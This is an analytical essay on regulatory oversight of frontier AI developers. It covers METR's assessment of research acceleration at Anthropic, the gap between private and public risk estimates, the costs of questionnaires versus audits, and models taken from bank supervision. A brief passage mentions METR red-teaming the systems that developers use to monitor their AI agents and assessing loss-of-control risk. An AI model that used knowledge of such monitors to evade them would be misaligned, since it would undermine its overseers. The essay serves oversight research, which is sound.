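Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help competitors speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so nobody outside can judge whether METR looked in the right places.

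### Other ways to measure the speed-up

The capability index is only one of several ways to measure how much AI helps researchers, so a single question about that help would produce confusing answers.

One alternative starts from the amount of code that a company's staff produce. In July, METR (2026) worked through what such figures would imply for Anthropic. Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and that AI multiplies their output of code by M. A standard economic formula then gives the overall gain in their productivity as M^β. With half their time spent on coding and eight times as much code, this is

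8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Other standard formulas gave gains between 2.33 and 2.91. All of them assume that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, useful output has risen only fourfold, and the gain falls to 2. The result also covers only researchers' speed. Researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily improve models twice as fast, because they may have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

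Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR (2026) still calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, mainly because they cost so little. Regulators have reason to be cautious about questions like "How much faster does AI make your staff?", since even an honest engineer may not know.

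### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR was able to read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

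The public sentence was defensible, since the central estimate was below two. But it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it, so few readers would guess from "not yet" that the company thought it might already have happened.

The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which contains a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing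 that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR therefore disputed how Anthropic described its progress but agreed with the company about the immediate danger, which is a fairly mild disagreement. However, Anthropic gave METR the private version knowing that METR would publish a review. A company with a worse gap between its private and public statements would have more reason to keep assessors away.

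### What a questionnaire could have obtained

A regulator with compulsory powers could have got a surprising amount of this material by letter.

| What METR used | What a regulator could get by letter |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released and unreleased models | The same scores, if the form asks for dates and test settings |
| Training compute and headcount | The same figures |
| The private version of the risk report | The document, if the request covers internal versions |
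| Staff surveys | The results, with the same weaknesses |
| Interviews with about 15 employees | Only the company's account of what its staff think |
| Alternative analyses of the scores | The raw data, which the regulator's own staff could analyse |
| A judgement on how much of the change is due to AI | The company's own guess |

The discrepancy in the August report is the clearest case. If Anthropic had been asked on a form only whether AI had doubled the speed of research, it would truthfully have answered "no". If the form had also required its central estimate, the range, and every internal document that gives either, Anthropic would have had to reveal that it thought a doubling plausible, or risk a fine for an incomplete reply. The finding depended on seeing a document, and METR didn't need to work on site at Anthropic to read it.

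Forms also work well for plain facts about companies' arrangements. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they had commissioned outside tests before release, and from whom. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and added that outside assessors had received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. Anyone could check this answer with those organisations.

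Follow-up questions are much harder to ask by letter. An analyst who sees scores rising faster will want to know whether the company bought more chips. If it didn't buy enough to explain the change, the analyst might then ask whether it hired better people or changed its benchmarks, and the answer will lead to another question. Ofcom gave TikTok eight weeks to answer its request about parental controls. At that pace, four rounds of questions would take 32 weeks, nearly three times as long as METR's whole assessment, and the models would have changed in the meantime. The interviews must also have helped METR decide which of many possible analyses made sense.

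The assessment was still some way from a complete audit. METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it depended on the company to tell it what data existed. The assessment looks closer to the second level than the third in Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear right answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work.

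### Google DeepMind's contrary report

METR's findings at Anthropic don't show whether other developers are speeding up too. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

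The two developers may differ, or they may have measured different things. Each used its own index, and the choice of baseline alone can produce the disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's index rises by 10 points in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Progress in 2026 is then twice as fast as in 2024 but only a third faster than in 2025, which a cautious analyst might put down to noise. METR's own estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

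Google DeepMind's account has shifted as well. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the help was new or the gains were no larger than they would have been without it. An assessor inside the company could ask which explanation is correct.

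No single assessor has tested both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's claims. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on how to analyse AI's effect on a developer's own progress, so a method exists. But Google DeepMind would have to agree to the kind of access that Anthropic gave, or a law would have to require it.

### One assessor at several developers

In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that humans lose control of frontier models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the work combined technical access to each company's models with a review of non-public information about capabilities, alignment and control measures. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a Frontier Risk Report on the whole pilot. It also lists Amazon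 as a company with which it has piloted such assessments.

This is close to a sweep made up of audits. The same people saw confidential evidence from four rivals within two months and could judge which had the better controls. But the public can't read the company reports, so a customer or government without a copy can compare the four little better than before. The rivals had to trust METR not to pass on their secrets, and would probably have shared less if METR had planned to publish a ranking.

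METR has also tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their companies, and has published a report on each attempt. These exercises are a promising model for a regulator because they test a safety practice directly. If the same team spends the same amount of time on the same attacks at both companies, a difference in its success rate probably reflects a difference in the monitoring. If each company is tested by a different team, the difference could just as well reflect the attackers' skill.

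Other common tests look only at the models. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic said at the time that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

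### Consent, redaction and scope

METR can assess only companies that agree to let it in. The four companies in its pilot didn't include xAI or DeepSeek, and the developers that refuse assessors may well be those with the most to hide. Under a White House accord that Anthropic says it has signed, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge isn't legally binding. A company that dislikes a report can also decline to renew the arrangement, which gives assessors who want to come back a reason to avoid displeasing it.

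The redactions have already led to a dispute in Britain. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. A week later, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the material could help other developers to speed up. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. In a reply with the same title, sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that having a good reason not to publish commercial secrets does not justify withholding them from a committee that scrutinises the risks.

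Byrne's argument is stronger, at least in principle. Anthropic says it is worried about rivals, and they wouldn't see a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. But a parliamentary committee isn't set up to guard such secrets, and a regulator with secure premises would be better suited to receive it. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion that the US Congress should subpoena the company.

Redaction also slows the improvement of assessment methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature. Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody agrees on how to measure that risk. If assessors publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't find the mistakes in their reasoning, and no standard will develop.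 When the October access began, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

A thorough assessment can also miss problems in areas it doesn't examine. METR spent its eleven weeks on research speed, so its report provides no evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights or handles incidents. OpenAI's four assessors each have an agreed scope, and none of them will examine a subject outside all four scopes. The SEC's routine examiners had access to fund companies' records for years but missed the secret trading deals because they had judged the risk to be low. To guard against this, an agreement could reserve part of the assessors' time, perhaps a fifth, for subjects they choose without telling the company in advance.

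Assessors who share an office with the staff they assess may also come to adopt the staff's views. The New York Fed moved its bank supervisors back to its own building with this risk in mind. The problem could be worse in AI safety, a small field in which assessors may later work for the companies they assess. So far, METR's record doesn't suggest that it has become lenient. It criticised Anthropic's February report, and in November it published an unwelcome finding about the August one.

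### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed the rules for about half of 473 such factories, chosen at random. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

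Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles. The repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Even if every factory that the auditors reported really was over the limit, their sensitivity was at most

7 / 59 ≈ 12 per cent.

These auditors had all the access they needed, including site visits and the right instruments. But many simply wrote down a number just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

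The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment and the repeat measurements. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and assigning one at random might mean sending experts on deception to examine the security of a data centre.

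Under Gujarat's old system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which is an important improvement. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, and it acknowledges that several developers have given it access and free usage for its evaluations, research and engineering. That is a much weaker tie than a fee. But METR can't do its work without access, and each company decides whether to grant it, so companies can still choose their auditor, as the Gujarat factories did.

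Repeat checks would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. A second assessor could rerun a random fifth of the first one's analyses on the same internal data. Because the first assessor wouldn't know which analyses would be rerun, it would have a reason to be careful with all of them. OpenAI has four assessors under contract and could arrange this now, although a regulator would have to choose the sample for the check to be credible.

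### The case for continuous supervision

A government could solve the problem of consent by giving its own officials the access that METR negotiated. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments supervise frontier developers as they supervise banks. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level without first suspecting an offence. They also have discretion to act on what they learn, from giving informal advice to ordering a company to delay a product.

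Under Wills's plan, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first the supervisors would mostly collect regular reports, ask further questions and pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Since they would see what happens before release, they could learn of a jump in capabilities, or of a company's internal use of a new model, while the public knew nothing.

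The argument for supervision is that legislators don't yet know which rules would make frontier AI safer, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so heavy restrictions now might do more harm than good. Supervision lets a government build expertise and postpone strict rules until it knows whether it needs them. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervision gives officials a great deal of power with limited accountability. Wills would allow it only where no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could work. Wills believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

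The speed-up at Anthropic supports the argument about information. The evidence was inside the company and changed within months, and METR needed many conversations to interpret it. A supervisor with a permanent team would have had the private risk report in August and could have asked about the gap immediately. It could then have asked Google DeepMind the same questions, and Google DeepMind would have had to answer.

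Wills concedes several drawbacks. Supervisors may defer too much to the companies, especially if the companies can offer them far higher salaries. They may make arbitrary decisions, or block useful innovations out of excessive caution. Companies may not know what they must do to comply, and the supervisors' remit may expand from the worst risks to lesser ones. Wills thinks careful design and good recruitment can limit these problems, but explains only briefly how in the summary of the case. Rotating staff between companies, for instance, would make them less attached to any one company, but the team would lose some of the detailed knowledge that justified making it permanent.

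Supervisors' access would also make them a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public AI models at its expense, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treats both incidents as near misses and has increased its spending on security. An agency that held the secrets of a dozen developers would attract more capable attackers than a non-profit does. Supervisors could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material on each company's own machines and taking away only their notes.

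Cotra's point that the science is immature favours supervision over fixed rules, because nobody could write good rules yet. But it also means that a supervisor who delays a release may have little more than personal judgement to offer as a reason, which the developer will find hard to appeal against. A legislature could respond by first granting the power to gather information, then adding powers to intervene as the methods improve. Companies would have less to fear from officials who can only request and read information, though they might also take them less seriously.

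Computing power would be an awkward basis for deciding which companies either set of powers covers, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A law could instead cover any company whose models are within a year of the best available, which would include small developers as soon as they catch up. Neither rule would help with a developer that keeps its staff, computers and records in another country. A British or American supervisor could interview engineers in London or San Francisco, but would still have to request information from DeepSeek in writing.

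## What each method costs, and how to divide effort between them

Few governments will pay for a permanent team of supervisors at every frontier developer. The rest have to decide how to divide their effort between questioning all the companies and examining a few, which depends partly on what each method costs. Governments have published cost figures for both methods, though most come from industries older than AI.

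### The hours behind a questionnaire

The most relevant estimate comes from the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on AI, which never took effect (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Each quarter they would have emailed the Department a notice of these activities, then answered its questions on the subjects listed in President Biden's executive order. The Department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

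For a dozen developers, that comes to about 417 hours each, or a quarter of one employee's working year. This seems low, since it leaves about 100 hours a quarter to find the information, have engineers and lawyers check it, and answer follow-up questions. The Department had surveyed developers in January 2024, so its estimate had some basis. But it also planned to collect the reports under its existing clearance for industry surveys, and a low estimate made that easier to justify.

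Companies would have had 30 days to answer the first set of questions, but only seven for each round of clarification. Without extensions, they would have had 51 days in all to answer the first set and three rounds of clarification, less time than Ofcom gave TikTok to answer a single request.

The FTC has to publish similar estimates for its regular orders to tobacco companies, which ask about sales and marketing. In 2024 the FTC put the work at 3,540 hours a year and the labour cost at $407,100, or $115 an hour. An earlier FTC estimate was 1,980 hours for up to 15 requests, or 132 hours each. Adding questions to an existing order can take little time. The FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2021) estimated that one addition would take 106 hours for at most ten recipients.

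An agency that writes to fewer than ten AI developers to avoid clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act might still need it. In the same notice, the FTC thought that its ten orders could cover 15 "persons" under the Act, because some parent companies would have to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries.

At the tobacco companies' rate of $115 an hour, the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours would cost $575,000, or about $48,000 per developer. AI engineers and their lawyers cost much more per hour, so the actual cost could be several times higher.

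Companies often say that official estimates of the burden of responding are too low. In 2013 the FTC proposed a study of businesses that buy patents and make money by asserting them against alleged infringers. It received 70 comments, most of them supportive, and narrowed its questions in response, for example by working with the patent office so that it could request less data that was already public. IPWatchdog (2014), a patent news site, still saw little evidence that the FTC had reduced the burden to a reasonable level. The FTC could answer that nobody had opposed the study, but the lack of opposition doesn't show how many hours companies spent responding. A regulator could find out by asking each company to record its hours and report them with its answers.

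Delay is a cost too. The FTC launched the patent study in September 2013 and didn't publish its report until October 2016.

### The price of an audit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms in Britain behave, publishes what it costs to examine single firms. It can require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it used this power 31 times that year, most often to look into financial crime. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each.

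Some reviews are far cheaper. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), an answer to a freedom of information request, gives a total of £624,784 for three reviews of insurance firms, or about £208,000 each. The other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has the same power. It commissioned 14 reviews in 2025/26 for an estimated £7.0 million, or £500,000 each, down from 28 reviews for £22.2 million the year before. It says part of the fall came from cheaper reviews of firms' regulatory reporting. Only six of the 14 had finished, so the 2025/26 total could change.

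Firms complain about these bills. Nazir's *Advice firms turn to early intervention* quotes Rekha Cooke, a lawyer, who says a review can easily cost more than £1.5 million, take up a firm's time and damage its reputation. Some firms now correct problems voluntarily, or agree to restrictions, before the FCA orders a review. The FCA says that a review is one of several tools and that it chooses the most proportionate one for each case. If the threat of a review makes firms fix real problems, a count of audit findings would not include that benefit. But a firm might also accept restrictions on harmless business because defending it would cost more.

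The money would hardly matter to a leading AI developer, since £2.5 million is 0.025 per cent of a turnover of £10 billion. Its specialists' time is harder to replace. An audit of weight security needs help from the engineers who would otherwise be improving that security. If a security team of 30 had to lend five people for three months, it would lose about 4 per cent of its working time that year.

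### Costs that the estimates leave out

Small developers bear a heavier burden for their size because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Even a company with one model has to read the request, work out what the definitions mean and find the records. The Commerce Department's 417 hours would take up about 1.2 per cent of a year's working time at a company with 20 employees, but only 0.005 per cent at a company with 5,000. An average FCA review would cost a start-up with £20 million in revenue an eighth of that revenue.

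The Commerce Department concluded that its proposal would have no significant effect on small companies, because only well-resourced companies had enough computing power to exceed the thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that such thresholds could burden open-source projects and also miss high-performing models. It is hard to fix both problems by moving a threshold, because a lower one would cover more of the strong models but also more of the small projects. A regulator could instead send small developers a shorter form and fund audits through a levy proportional to revenue.

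Developers may also have to answer several governments. If five governments each sent a yearly questionnaire that took 400 hours to answer, a company would spend 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If 70 per cent of the questions were identical and the company could reuse its answers to them, the total would fall to 880 hours (400 + 4 × 120). Governments can also avoid asking again for information they already have. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, companies that had completed its January survey would have reported only what had changed.

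Bank supervisors go further and rely on each other's examinations. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, tell the Federal Reserve's staff not to examine a bank themselves if they can reasonably rely on its primary supervisor. Staff can't justify their own examination just because the Federal Reserve would have done it differently, but they may be able to justify one if the primary supervisor won't share its information in time.

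AI regulators would find this harder, because the secrecy that protects companies' answers also limits sharing. The law behind the Commerce Department's proposal forbids disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. Also, if regulators share audits and the first regulator overlooks a weakness, the others will overlook it too.

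Security details are the most dangerous to collect. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. If each of five governments held a copy and had a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 per cent.

A single theft could expose the defences of all twelve developers. Regulators can reduce the damage by asking for results rather than designs. For instance, they could ask when a company last tested its defences, how many serious weaknesses it found and how long it took to fix them, without requesting a diagram of its network. But then they can't tell whether the test was hard.

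The last limit is the regulator's staff. If an audit takes five people four months, auditing twelve developers would take 20 people a year, which is more than half of the European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit. If a questionnaire takes one person a month to read, reading twelve would take that person a year.

The FCA uses outside reviewers to work around its own limits. Its 31 reviews were carried out by 11 firms, but in 26 cases the company under review appointed the reviewer. That is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that produced so many false pollution readings in Gujarat, although the FCA sets the scope and can appoint the reviewer itself. Outside reviewers also don't replace a regulator's own staff. The PRA's operating costs were £350 million in 2025/26, 50 times the estimated cost of the reviews it commissioned.

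### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. There are N = 12 developers, and each has a chance p = 0.5 of having a hidden fault, so on average six of them have one. The regulator has a budget of 32 units. A questionnaire costs 1 unit per company and detects an existing fault with probability q = 0.3, while an audit costs 10 units per company and detects one with probability a = 0.9. Neither method produces false alarms.

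If the regulator spends its budget on audits, it can afford three. When it picks the companies at random, it finds on average

3pa = 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 faults.

If it only sends the questionnaire to everyone, it spends 12 units and finds

Npq = 12 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.8 faults.

It can also do both, because the sweep leaves 20 units, enough for two audits. It should audit companies that the questionnaire did not flag. Since there are no false alarms, an audit of a flagged company would only confirm a fault that the regulator already knows about. The chance that an unflagged company has the fault is

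p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41,

so the combined plan finds

Npq + 2a × p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) ≈ 1.8 + 0.74 = 2.54 faults.

This changes if companies game the questionnaire. The last column shows the results when gaming cuts the questionnaire's sensitivity to 0.05.

| Plan | Cost in units | Faults found, q = 0.3 | Faults found, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random audits | 30 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
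| Sweep alone | 12 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| Sweep, then two audits of unflagged companies | 32 | 2.54 | 1.18 |

With gaming, audits alone find the most. The sweep alone falls behind them once q drops below 0.225, and the combined plan once q drops below about 0.08. (The three audits leave 2 units unspent. If the regulator used them for two questionnaires, the break-even for the combined plan would rise to about 0.10.)

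A regulator won't know in advance whether companies will game its questions. Compared with audits alone, the combined plan finds 1.19 more faults if they don't and 0.17 fewer if they do, so it finds more on average unless the regulator is more than about 87 per cent sure of gaming. The chance that a sweep flags nobody is 0.85^12, or 14 per cent, if the answers are honest, and 74 per cent if they are gamed. A regulator that gets twelve replies with nothing to flag therefore has some evidence of gaming, and good reason to put more of next year's budget into audits.

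The result also depends on the ratio of an audit's cost to a questionnaire's. A questionnaire finds more faults per dollar than an audit if q is greater than a divided by this ratio. The next table applies this rule to the British prices, assuming a questionnaire cost of $48,000, an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and an audit sensitivity of 0.9.

| Price of an audit | Questionnaires for the same money | Break-even sensitivity |
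|---|---|---|
| £208,000 (the three FCA insurance reviews) | 6 | 0.16 |
| £500,000 (average PRA review) | 14 | 0.07 |
| £2.5 million (average FCA review) | 68 | 0.01 |

At the highest audit price, even a very poor questionnaire is worth sending first. But if the Commerce Department underestimated the hours a questionnaire takes by a factor of five, all three break-even figures would be five times higher, and a cheap audit would be a better first step than most questionnaires. The table also leaves out the regulator's own costs and the time companies spend helping their auditors.

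The calculation counts every fault equally, which favours sweeps. A regulator would give up several minor findings to learn that someone can copy a developer's weights unnoticed. A questionnaire is least likely to reveal faults that the company doesn't know about, and those may also be harder for auditors to find. If companies answered honestly and audits detected only 70 per cent of the faults the questionnaire missed, the combined plan would find 2.38 faults, still the most of any plan.

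In practice, some answers raise false alarms, because a company can misread a question or report a problem that turns out to be trivial. The regulator would then have to spend part of its audit budget on flagged companies, though it might be able to clear up many of these cases with a phone call.

### Using audits to correct a sweep's total

A regulator may want to know how common a fault is, as well as which companies have it. If it knows how accurate its questionnaire is, it can estimate the true rate from the reported one. It needs the questionnaire's sensitivity and also its specificity, which is the probability that the method clears a company that doesn't have the fault. Faulty companies that the questionnaire catches and sound companies that it wrongly flags both add to the reported rate:

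reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for imperfect medical tests. If a sweep flags two of twelve developers, the reported rate is 16.7 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 1, the estimated true rate is 0.167 / 0.3, or 56 per cent (six or seven developers). If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the estimate falls to 47 per cent. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula gives no estimate, because the questionnaire flags sound and faulty companies equally often.

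The estimate depends heavily on the sensitivity. If the sweep flags two developers, a sensitivity of 0.2 implies that ten have the fault, while 0.15 implies more than thirteen, which is impossible in an industry of twelve. The estimate also varies by chance. If six developers have the fault and the sensitivity is 0.3, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.7^6) that the sweep flags none of them, and the corrected estimate would then be zero.

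Audits can measure the questionnaire's sensitivity, but two are too few to do it well. Only companies with the fault provide evidence about sensitivity, and if the regulator picks two companies at random, there is a 25 per cent chance that neither has it. If both have it and the questionnaire missed both, the estimated sensitivity is zero, but true values up to about 0.84 are compatible with that result at the usual 95 per cent level. To measure a sensitivity of 0.3 with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the regulator would need about 21 faulty companies, more than the whole industry contains.

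Another problem with the combined plan is that it sends auditors only to unflagged companies, so they can never see a fault that the questionnaire caught. They can instead estimate how many unflagged companies are faulty. With two flagged developers and ten unflagged ones, the estimated total of faulty companies is two if neither of two audits finds a fault, seven if one does, and twelve if both do. (The totals would be slightly higher after allowing for what the auditors miss.) These estimates are far too imprecise for a regulator to publish as the industry's rate.

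It can get larger numbers by checking individual answers. Auditors could compare 30 answers with the logs at each of two developers, which makes 60 comparisons. But answers from the same company tend to be wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 60 comparisons contain about as much information as

60 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 9

independent ones. Checking five answers at each of twelve developers also takes 60 comparisons but is worth about 33. This is one reason why the 2003 sweep on missed discounts, which covered 43 brokers, measured its error rate so much better than a couple of deep audits could have. An AI regulator could also pool several years of results, as long as it kept the questions the same.

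### Resident teams and horizontal reviews at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve already combines the two methods for the largest American banks. Each bank has a dedicated team, and other groups specialise in subjects such as capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Structure and Governance*, these groups are responsible for keeping a view across banks. They run the horizontal examinations and also take part in examinations of single banks. Some staff combine the two roles. For example, the Federal Reserve says each liquidity specialist works for the liquidity group but follows one bank.

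A horizontal examination can work in two ways, which the Federal Reserve sometimes combines. Either one team examines every bank, or each bank's regular examiners follow a shared plan. A single team probably makes the findings more comparable, since the same people judge every bank. A bank's regular examiners are more likely to notice when an answer doesn't fit what they already know about the bank.

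The Federal Reserve approves the year's plans for all the banks together, so it can decide which subjects it needs to compare across banks. It examines a bank alone when an activity matters mainly at that bank, or when supervisors already understand the industry's range of practice. These examinations usually include tests of actual transactions. Before the Federal Reserve sends a bank its findings, experienced supervisors from across the programme discuss them and often compare them with similar problems at other banks. This helps prevent one team from treating a problem as serious when another team would let it pass.

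An AI regulator could copy this on a small scale by assigning one or two people to each developer and having a group of security specialists visit all twelve in turn. The visitors would arrive knowing what the other developers do, and the resident staff could tell them whom to speak to.

However, the Federal Reserve has recently been cutting back its comparisons of banks. In an October 2025 statement, it told staff to limit horizontal reviews. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, had warned against narrowing oversight. Under the April 2026 version of the statement, by Guynn and Williams, staff should no longer conduct horizontal reviews of large banks unless the deputy director of supervision decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. Staff should also pay less attention to procedures and documents that pose no material risk to a bank. The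 Federal Reserve is rewriting its *LISCC manuals* to match. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve was also reorganising its supervision into five regions and planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

The new rules for horizontal reviews require examiners to measure banks against supervisory expectations, not against the best practice they find in the group. Otherwise one bank's extra spending could become a requirement for all the others. This approach is worth considering for AI, but it is hard to apply to frontier developers because few settled expectations exist yet, and the best developer's practice may be the only evidence of what is feasible.

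The second rule is that the companies in a review should receive its results in confidence, including comparisons between them. A developer that learned it took five times as long as its rivals to review misuse alerts could act on that without any publicity. With only a dozen companies, some would guess whose figures were whose, so the regulator might have to give each one only its own result and the median.

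Guynn and Williams also tell examiners to accept a bank's internal audit as proof that it has fixed a problem, provided the audit department is sound, and not to test whether the fix lasts. This saves work for both the examiners and the bank. Applying the same rule to an AI developer would be risky unless its internal auditors were as independent as a good bank's, and a regulator would have to examine the auditors first to find out.

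### The Bank of England's security tests

British financial regulators combine the two methods by starting with audits of single firms and comparing the results afterwards. In a programme called CBEST, testers imitate capable attackers, such as foreign states and criminal groups, and try to break into a firm's live systems. Every year the regulators summarise the results without naming anyone, and the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) gives the purpose as sharing the lessons with the whole financial sector.

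The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times, or about 36 times per test. Some firms had not installed security updates. At others, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, or the help desk did little to check who was calling. The summary sorts such weaknesses into five groups and links each to a published security standard, so firms that were not tested can also look up what to fix.

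The firms had also rated how well they gather and use information about attackers, and their average scores were above their targets in all four areas of the assessment. Both results can be true, since a firm can follow the news about hackers closely and still store passwords badly. But a regulator that had only the self-assessments would have had little reason to worry.

The summary doesn't show how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so readers can't use it to estimate how common any weakness is. The tests also aren't fully comparable, because testers choose scenarios to suit each firm's most important services. The regulators have partly addressed the cost by adding a second scheme, STAR-FS, which extends similar testing to a wider range of firms. They also say CBEST tests can involve other countries' regulators, which could spare a firm from repeating the same test.

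A similar programme could test how well developers protect their model weights. CBEST testers most often use scenarios involving a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or a malicious insider, and a thief might use any of these against an AI company. If the testers ran one common scenario at every developer before the tailored ones, the regulator could publish how many of the twelve had stopped it, and the methods that worked, without describing any company's defences.
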